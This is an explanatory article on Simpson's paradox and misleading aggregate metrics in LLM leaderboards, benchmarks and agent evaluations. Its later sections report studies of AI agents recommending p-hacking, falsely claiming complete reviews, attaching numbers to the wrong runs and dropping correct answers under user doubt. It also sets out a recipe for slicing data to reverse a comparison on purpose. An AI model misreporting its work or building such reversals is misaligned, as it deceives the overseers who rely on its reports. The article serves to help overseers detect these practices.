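Weighting known categories also cannot reveal failures in groups that nobody has labelled. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) describes MIT research on models moved to a new setting, such as a different hospital. The model that was best on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data, a failure that the average masked. The researchers used an algorithm that searches for examples on which the usual ranking fails, so the range shows how bad such groups can be, not what a typical group of patients would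 experience.

### Leaderboards based on votes

Arena, formerly called LMArena and Chatbot Arena, ranks models by people's preferences. A user enters a prompt, sees responses from two models and votes for the better one. A model's raw win rate then depends on its opponents. In this example, each model gets 1,000 votes:

| | Against a strong model | Against a weak model | All votes |
|---|---|---|---|
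| Model A | 288/800 (36%) | 152/200 (76%) | 440/1,000 (44%) |
| Model B | 60/200 (30%) | 560/800 (70%) | 620/1,000 (62%) |

This is a strict Simpson reversal. Model A does better against both opponents but has the lower total because it mostly faced the strong one.

Arena avoids this problem by using the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a single rating. If *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ are the ratings of A and B, the probability that A beats B is

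P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400))

A 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning, and a 50-point lead means a 57% chance. A computer finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. For the votes in the table, those ratings are about 1,100 for A, 1,050 for B, 1,200 for the strong opponent and 900 for the weak one. They correctly rank A above B.

Leaderboards can also correct for how often each pair of models is compared. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) describes weighting each vote by the inverse of that pair's share of the data, so that common pairings do not dominate the fit. The method resembles inverse propensity weighting for recommendations.

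Neither correction accounts for differences in prompts. Suppose A and B never meet, and each faces only model C:

| | Coding prompts | Writing prompts | All votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's wins against C | 160/200 (80%) | 320/800 (40%) | 480/1,000 (48%) |
| B's wins against C | 600/800 (75%) | 70/200 (35%) | 670/1,000 (67%) |

A does better against C on both kinds of prompt, but the Bradley-Terry model would rate B about 137 points above A. This happens because B met C mostly on coding prompts, and C is a weaker opponent at coding than at writing. Hard prompts alone would not cause it, because both models in a vote answer the same prompt. A and B could get different mixes of prompts if they joined the leaderboard at different times and users' interests changed in between, much as visitors change during a ramp-up.

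Direct votes between A and B would help, since both would answer the same prompts. The leaderboard could also fit separate ratings for coding and writing, then combine them with the same weights for every model. Arena's ten task categories overlap, however, because a prompt can belong to several of them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists two assumptions behind Arena's scores: the votes come from an unbiased sampling process, and a chain of comparisons connects every model to every other. Moondra and colleagues found that the second assumption can fail in small groups. In votes on Italian creative writing, Llama 4 Maverick beat GPT-4.1 Mini and o3 beat an experimental Nova model, but neither of the first two models was compared with either of the others. The fit still ranked all four.

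Giving each model a single rating also implies that odds multiply. If A beats B with odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 3 to 1, A should beat C with odds of 6 to 1. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that such predictions can be miscalibrated for related versions of a model.

### One ranking for many languages

Moondra and colleagues used Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages to ask whether one ranking can represent everyone. The data contained 89,193 votes with a winner and 19,375 ties. The overall ranking gave the actual winner a probability of at least 70% in only about 11% of votes.

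In rankings for individual language families, the top five models overall moved by 5 to 14 places on average, and Grok 4 fell to 52nd for the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew. Scores were also spread much more widely in rankings based on language than in the overall ranking or rankings based only on task. Moondra and colleagues take this as evidence that people who use the same language agree more with one another.

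Differences between languages are plausible, but several of the supporting figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The paper reports that 72% of votes with a winner cancel out, each offset by an opposite vote on the same two models, though it also gives the share as nearly two thirds. Even with no differences between languages, 72% would cancel if the better model in every pair won 64% of the votes. The paper also gives the leading model a 53% chance of winning with a 50-point gap, but its own formula gives 57%.

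Small groups may account for some of the wide spread. Moondra and colleagues fitted separate rankings to groups with as few as 50 votes and tested each ranking on the votes used to fit it. A model with only three votes in a group can win them all by chance and get an extreme rating, which makes the ranking look more decisive than it would on new votes. Random groups had a smaller spread, which is evidence against this explanation if those groups were equally small.

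The proposed solution is a small set of rankings, five of which covered 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking at the same threshold. But a vote counts as covered if any of the five predicts it well enough. Even a ranking and its reverse could together cover nearly every vote if their scores were far enough apart. A user still has to know which ranking applies before choosing a model, and language helps with this because the user knows it in advance.

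Moondra and colleagues mention Simpson's paradox only as an analogy. Their results are evidence of masking rather than a reversal, because they do not show a model that wins in every language and loses overall.

### Models that are nearly tied

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, asked whether small gaps between models' scores persist when the selection of test items changes. In educational testing, an item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if one group does better on it than another group of equal ability. Here the groups were five model families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi.

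The study worked in four steps:

1. Divide the people and organisations that published the models into two halves.
2. Use the models from one half to find items that favour some families after allowing for general ability. Keep the 50% of items with the least family effect within each topic and difficulty level.
3. Weight the remaining items so that each topic and difficulty level keeps its original share of the score, then score the models from the other half. Swap the halves and repeat.
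4. Compare the result with 1,000 random selections of the same size and composition.

Zheng and Yang then looked at pairs from different families whose original scores were within one percentage point, and counted how many changed order:

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Changed order with selected items | Changed order with random items | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | +28.6 points |
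| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | +16.9 |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | +24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | +19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

Four of the five benchmarks had many more changes in order than random item selection would produce. On MMLU-Pro, the original order of a near-tied pair predicted its order on the selected items only slightly better than chance. WinoGrande had no more changes than random selection would produce, but random selection alone changed the order of a third of its near-tied pairs.

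The overall rankings were stable. Kendall's τ between the old and new rankings was at least 0.900 on every benchmark, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of pairs from different families changed order. These results are a reason to distrust a lead of half a point, but not a lead of 10 points.

These changes are not Simpson reversals, because both models answer the same items and only the selection and weights change. The changes also do not prove that the selected items make a better test. An item that favours one family may measure a skill that family really has, and Zheng and Yang warn against removing items for favouring one family. No family gained consistently across benchmarks. A blind check of the items' content by two language models found no clear type of question behind the effect.

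Adjusting for ability in a different way reduced the excess in the four benchmarks to between 7.5 and 23.1 points. Pairs from the same family also had an excess of about 10 points, so family differences explain only part of the result.

Sampling error is a separate reason to distrust small gaps in scores. *The Leaderboard Lottery* simulated new samples of prompts with data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that the reported winner was the best model only 0% to 58% of the time, depending on the task. The paper proposes reporting a set of plausible winners. More prompts of the same kind would reduce this error but would not settle which kinds a benchmark should contain.

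### The search for a real example

There seems to be no published example of a strict Simpson reversal between two language models, although one may exist under another name or appear without comment in a paper's detailed results. The lack of examples is not very surprising, because most benchmarks give every model the same questions and score them by accuracy.

Reversals are more likely where users choose both the model and the task, as they do with coding agents, which use language models to write and change software. The agents submit their changes as pull requests, and a project's maintainers decide whether to merge them. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,156 pull requests by five agents. Maintainers accepted 82% of changes to documentation but 66% of new features. The agents also had different mixes of tasks, with new features making up 53% of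 Claude Code's pull requests and 29% of GitHub Copilot's.

No pair of agents shows a strict reversal, because in each of the ten pairs the agent with the higher overall rate also did better on at least one type of task. For example, Devin did better than OpenAI Codex on changes to tests (64.7% to 59.6%) but had a lower overall rate (61.6% to 77.9%), and Codex did better on bug fixes (83.0% to 45.6%).

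The choice of data still affected the ranking. Pinna and colleagues started from 33,596 pull requests and kept only closed ones with a suitable licence and a review or comment from someone other than the creator. Copilot's acceptance rate in this selection was 68.0%, higher than Devin's. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), Codex again came first, with an average of 83%, but Copilot came last, with 45%.

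Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, used all 33,596 pull requests and counted those still open as not merged. Their figures imply merge rates of about 43% for Copilot and 54% for Devin, the reverse of their order in the filtered data.

Their main comparison comes closest to a Simpson reversal, but it concerns ways of working, not models. Pull requests that listed a co-author, usually a human, had a merge rate of 53.8%, compared with 79.8% for the others. The results for each agent mostly point the other way:

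| Agent | Share with a co-author | Merged with a co-author | Merged without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1.2% | 78.3% | 82.6% | −4.4 points |
| Copilot | 89.4% | 47.4% | 6.2% | +41.2 |
| Cursor | 69.8% | 66.3% | 62.7% | +3.7 |
| Devin | 95.9% | 55.1% | 21.6% | +33.5 |
| Claude Code | 76.7% | 60.2% | 55.1% | +5.1 |

Yu and colleagues call this a textbook Simpson's paradox because their definition requires only that most subgroups have the opposite trend to the pooled data. The reversal is not strict, since Codex is an exception. Codex also causes the reversal, because it submitted 65% of all pull requests, rarely listed a co-author and had a high merge rate. Without Codex, the pooled merge rates would be about 53% with a co-author and 33% without, a difference in the same direction as for the other four agents.

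The results for each agent are misleading too. When Yu and colleagues compared pull requests by the same agent within the same project, Devin's difference fell from 33.5 points to 1.6. Copilot's remained large at 36.2, but more than half of its pull requests without a co-author were labelled as unfinished drafts, and most contained only one commit (a saved set of changes). Among pull requests with several commits, Copilot's difference was 4.8 points and could easily be due to chance. Only 38 of these had no co-author, too few to reliably detect an effect smaller than about 22 points.

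## AI systems that analyse and report test results, since 2025

The reversals in ramp-ups, bandit tests and logged data arise by accident from unequal mixes. Someone who chooses how to slice the data after seeing the results can also create a reversal on purpose, using only true figures. Companies now use AI systems to analyse A/B tests. AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with software tools, also write reports on their own work.

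### Building a reversal on purpose

Percus and Percus (2018), in *The Inverse Simpson Paradox (How to win without overtly cheating)*, a paper they first posted in 2008, show how to split nearly any comparison into two groups that both point the other way. Suppose system A succeeds in 60 of 100 cases and system B in 50 of 100. Someone who wants B to look better could sort the cases in any of these ways after seeing the outcomes:

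| Division | A in group 1 | B in group 1 | A in group 2 | B in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 58/60 (96.7%) | 30/30 (100%) | 2/40 (5.0%) | 20/70 (28.6%) |
| Level | 48/60 (80.0%) | 32/40 (80.0%) | 12/40 (30.0%) | 18/60 (30.0%) |
| Less suspicious | 52/70 (74.3%) | 29/35 (82.9%) | 8/30 (26.7%) | 21/65 (32.3%) |

The extreme division produces a strict Simpson's reversal. Almost all cases in group 1 are successes, and the group holds 60% of A's cases but only 30% of B's. A reader might wonder why group 1 has so few failures.

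Percus and Percus give a recipe for a division that looks more natural. The reporter picks two success rates, one below both totals and one above, such as 30% and 80%. Both systems get exactly those rates if the share of each system's cases in the high group is

(total rate − low rate) / (high rate − low rate)

This share is 60% for A and 40% for B in the level division, which is enough to remove A's lead. With shares further apart, at 70% and 35%, B can win both groups, as in the last row.

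The reporter still needs plausible names for the groups, and an AI system might choose "tasks that went smoothly" and "tasks that needed several attempts". These sound like levels of difficulty, but they partly describe the outcome, so the same task can be in the first group for one tested system and in the second for the other.

Small leads are much easier to overturn this way. By the product formula for two slices, a reversal can occur only if the mix gap times the difficulty gap exceeds the pooled lead. If the two gaps are equal, each must exceed about 32 points to reverse a 10-point lead, but just over 10 points is enough to reverse a 1-point lead.

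Statistical significance gives little protection against the trick, although Percus and Percus treat it as the main obstacle. In the extreme division, A's overall lead is 1.4 standard errors, while B's lead in group 2 is 3.7. The second figure is meaningless because the usual formula assumes that the outcomes did not influence the grouping, and here they did. In the less suspicious division, B's leads are only about 1.0 and 0.6 standard errors, but with the same rates and 100 times as many cases, they would be about 10 and 6.

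The same arithmetic can arise in an honest analysis. In another of Percus and Percus's examples, hospital A saves 900 of 1,000 patients and hospital B saves 800 of 1,000. Yet B has the higher survival rate both among patients who arrived in good shape (590 of 600, against 870 of 900) and among those who arrived in poor shape (210 of 400, against 30 of 100). The subgroup results are probably the right guide if doctors recorded each patient's condition on arrival, but they are worthless if someone drew the line between good and poor shape after learning who survived, and the counts alone can't distinguish the two cases.

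Whoever reports test results can also gain by pooling data from separate tests. Percus and Percus mention a drug company that asked a regulator to combine two trials after its drug failed to beat a placebo in either one. The drug would have beaten the placebo in the combined data, but the regulator's panel refused the request. Percus and Percus present this as an attempted Simpson reversal, but they don't give the counts, and the combined result may have looked better only because the sample was larger.

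### When both systems face the same items

A Simpson's reversal cannot occur if systems A and B attempt the same 100 items and each item belongs to exactly one slice, because both systems then have the same proportion of items in each slice. Slice labels must describe the item, so labels such as "went smoothly", which describe a system's attempt at the item, are not allowed.

A reporter who chooses the categories after seeing the results can still mislead. Suppose systems A and B are tested on 100 items. Both solve the same 30, only A solves another 30, only B solves another 20, and neither solves the remaining 20. The reporter puts all the items that only A solved into one category and spreads those that only B solved over nine others. The reporter can then truthfully state that B beat A in nine of ten categories, although A solved ten more items overall.

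### Do language models recognise a reversal?

*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of common mistakes in causal inference. It has fifteen topics, including Simpson's paradox, with five simulated datasets and five wordings of the question for each. In one dataset, a drug seems to help patients overall but harms both the young and the old, because age influences who takes the drug and who recovers. The easiest wording of the question is about Simpson's paradox and identifies age as a confounder, while the hardest is only about whether the drug affects recovery.

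The models answered in two ways. In the direct test, they read the raw data and could not use code. In the other test, they saw the column names and ten rows, wrote a program to analyse the full dataset, and then interpreted its output. GPT-4o marked the answers. Full marks required an answer to identify the confounder, describe the results within the subgroups and explain that the overall result was misleading. These are the percentages of the available marks for Simpson's paradox:

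| Model | Direct answer | With code |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 46.9% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.7% | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 36.6% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.7% | 56.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.3% | 47.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.0% | 34.3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 24.0% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 22.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.4% | 9.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.0% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | 30.6% | 40.8% |

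Writing code raised the stronger models' scores a lot and lowered those of the three smallest, whose programs often failed. The scores without code probably understate the models' knowledge of the paradox, because each dataset had more than 500 rows, which the models had to tally without a calculator. A limit of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) may also have cut some answers short.

Hints raised scores substantially. Across all fifteen topics, o4-mini's score with code fell from 56.7% on the easiest wording to 32.8% on the hardest. Du and colleagues do not give this breakdown for Simpson's paradox alone. A user who does not suspect a reversal will not supply the hints.

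The slicing variable in the benchmark's Simpson datasets is also a confounder in every case, so a model that automatically uses the per-slice results could get full marks. Doing so would give the wrong answer in the loading-speed example, where the new version of the app changes which slice a user falls into.

Models can also report Simpson's paradox where there is none. Du and colleagues asked some models whether data on Dutch research grants showed a bias in favour of men. Every model tested attributed the raw difference between men and women either to bias or to Simpson's paradox. Du and colleagues' own analysis supported neither explanation, because women had not applied disproportionately to the more competitive fields and the differences within fields were consistent with chance.

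The names in a dataset can also affect a model's conclusions. Du and colleagues gave three models data on a drink called either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful whatever the data showed, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial every time. The demonstration is small, but it is relevant because whoever chooses the groups in a report usually names them too.

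*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) tested five models on 454 short written scenarios, about 12% of which involve Simpson's paradox. In one, department A admits a smaller share of applicants than department B overall but a larger share in both the sciences and the humanities. The model should reject the claim that A is less fair. The scenario states the reversal in words, so the model doesn't have to calculate anything.

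Chang gives no separate score for Simpson's paradox. The closest figures are for 304 scenarios about the effects of actions, which also cover confounding, selection bias and other errors. After each answer, Chang told the model that the answer might be wrong and asked it to think again, whether or not it had been right:

| Model | Accuracy at first | Accuracy after the challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 98.0% | 61.5% |
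| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6% | 20.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 87.2% |

When a user expressed doubt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned three quarters of its correct answers, and GPT-5.2 abandoned about one in eight. A model that spots a misleading total may therefore withdraw its objection if the user questions it. Most of the models gave in much less often when the user simply stated a mistaken opinion and asked them to agree.

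Neither study covers a model released in 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The newest models in Du and colleagues' benchmark date from April 2025, and the newest in Chang's study is GPT-5.2, from late 2025. The weaknesses found in these older models are still worth testing for.

### Meta's A/B-testing agent

An analyst who knows about Simpson's paradox may still choose the data badly. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev et al., 2026) describes an agent that helps staff at Meta retrieve, check and diagnose A/B test results. People still decide whether to launch a product change.

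In "a number of sessions", the agent recommended ways to make a result look significant, such as removing days on which the new variant had done badly. Daley and colleagues call this p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one passes a significance test. Some users asked for it. One asked whether the treatment was significant in any seven-day period, and another asked for valid reasons to remove a date that kept the result from being significant. Asher and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a request in this way can get coding agents to p-hack when they would otherwise refuse.

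Removing a few days can change a test's result substantially. Suppose the treatment in a 14-day test has no real effect and every day's result is equally noisy. Dropping the treatment's three worst days gives it, on average, a lead of more than one standard error. It would then look significantly better in about a fifth of such tests, instead of one in 40.

An agent that removes days from an A/B test is choosing which data to count. If the result reverses and the traffic split was constant, this is not a Simpson reversal, because each removed day disappears from both variants and their mixes stay equal. Removing data can be justified, as with the seven hours in which an editorial error made two versions of a Microsoft site differ, but the reason has to hold whichever variant the removed data favoured.

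Meta's main safeguard is that the language model selects which procedures to run and in what order, but ordinary code with fixed rules computes every number in the report. For a daily update, the agent looks up which dates have data, then requests results for exactly those dates. The tools reject dates outside the test and skip any that the testing platform has excluded. The system does not issue a report until every required section is complete and each table and figure links to the output of an analysis tool.

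These rules prevent invented numbers and missing sections, but correct code can still average a badly chosen set of days. Meta therefore audits completed sessions for signs of p-hacking. The audit looks for searches across metrics or time periods, and for exclusions made or tests extended because of the results someone had seen. It allows such searches when the aim is to find a fault. For launch decisions, the metrics, success criteria and length of the test should be fixed before it begins.

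Daley and colleagues do not report how many sessions involved p-hacking or how many of those the audit catches. They point out that an analyst's time used to limit such searches, and that an agent removes this limit because it runs each extra comparison in seconds.

### Agents' reports of their own work

An agent that reports on its own work controls both the analysis and the account of what it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, for example to find security problems in billing software or errors in mathematical proofs. All the files fitted within each model's context window, and the instructions did not encourage cheating. A file counted as read if the agent saw even one line unique to it.

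Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The final reports on those incomplete reviews were as follows:

- **52.8%** falsely claimed that the review was complete.
- **27.5%** did not mention the gap.
- **19.6%** admitted it.

Smyth and colleagues call the reports in the first two groups misleading. These reports accounted for 59% to 96% of incomplete reviews, depending on the model. Requiring agents to delegate work to other agents increased the number of files read, but for every model in that experiment, at least 83% of reports on reviews that were still incomplete were misleading.

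The agents also missed 58% of the planted defects when they falsely claimed a complete review, compared with 32% when they had opened every file. Part of this gap may be a mix effect, because the comparison pools five jobs that differed in both the share of files read and the difficulty of finding the defects. Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to demand thorough reading, since simpler jobs did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates do not apply to agents' work in general.

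If an agent reports that it found problems in 5% of the files but read only half of them, it has excluded the other half without disclosing it. The percentage therefore has the wrong denominator, and a reader cannot tell this from the report.

Reports can also attach real numbers to the wrong results. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined research papers that AI agents had written for a public benchmark. Only 21 of the benchmark's 135 papers had passed an integrity check. The researchers traced 256 numerical claims from 18 papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the claims without proper support used a number that was in the files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. A check that only looked for the number somewhere in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

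A report can therefore present the result for one slice as the total and still pass such a check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also describe a case study by Owen (2026) in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset, with little or no mention of the selection. Most of the claimed improvement disappeared without this selection. Choosing the best of ten equally good runs raises a score by about 1.5 times the typical variation between runs, even though every run uses the same test items.

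Agents' errors do not always make their results look better. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents rejected their own promising hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented these weak negative results as substantial findings. The agents had AI tools review their drafts, and none of the dozens of reviews recommended acceptance. The researchers who wrote the original papers also rejected both drafts.

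In these two cases, the agents stated negative conclusions more strongly than their evidence supported. This suggests that agents do not always exaggerate their success, so an overseer cannot assume that a disappointing result is reliable.

None of these studies reports an AI system using a Simpson reversal to make itself look better. They do document most of the practices this would involve, including favourable exclusions, undisclosed gaps and numbers attached to the wrong run. It is not known whether agents would combine them in this way. An agent could also report such a reversal without intending to deceive, if it searched many possible groupings for one that shows an improvement.

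### What an overseer should ask for

Someone who has to approve a model or a product change on the basis of such a report can make four requests. Each blocks some tricks and leaves others open:

| Request | What it blocks | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Successes and totals for every slice and option | Hiding unequal mixes behind percentages | Slices defined with knowledge of the outcomes |
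| Slices and weights fixed before the test | Sorting cases by outcome, or choosing weights that favour one option | Slices that earlier tests showed to be favourable, or that the option can change |
| The same items for both systems | Strict reversals in any plain average over complete, separate slices | A choice of items that suits one system |
| A list of all excluded items, days and runs | Dropping bad days or reporting only the best run | An incomplete list |

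Counts let the overseer check that the slices add up to the total and that the mixes match, but they are not enough to correct the result. In the less suspicious division of A and B, an overseer might notice the unequal mixes and standardise, using all 200 cases for the weights. That would give 51.7% for A and 58.8% for B, so the usual remedy for a Simpson reversal would support the misleading result. Standardising helps only if the slices were chosen properly, so the overseer needs a record of the slices dated before the test.

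The overseer should also ask whether the option being tested can change which slice a case belongs to. If it can, choosing the slices in advance does not make them suitable. In fairness tests, where people dispute which slices are right, the party under review should not choose them.

An A/B test relies on random assignment with a constant split instead of identical items. The overseer can compare the number of users in each slice with the planned split. If the split changed during the test, the overseer needs the counts for each epoch.

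The list of exclusions should come from automatic logs, since Smyth and colleagues found that agents' own accounts of what they had covered were often wrong. Each headline number should also link to the run that produced it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that tries to make these links by comparing the text around a number with the agent's files. Human reviewers agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it approved. But it approved only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the others were also traceable, so claims that fail the check should go to a human reader rather than be rejected automatically.

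A reporter that meets all four requests could still run twenty tests and show the overseer only the best one. Kirgis and colleagues describe a version of this problem in research, where a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences and announce only the acceptances. To prevent such selective reporting, the overseer needs a record of every test at the moment it starts, including those the reporter later abandons.
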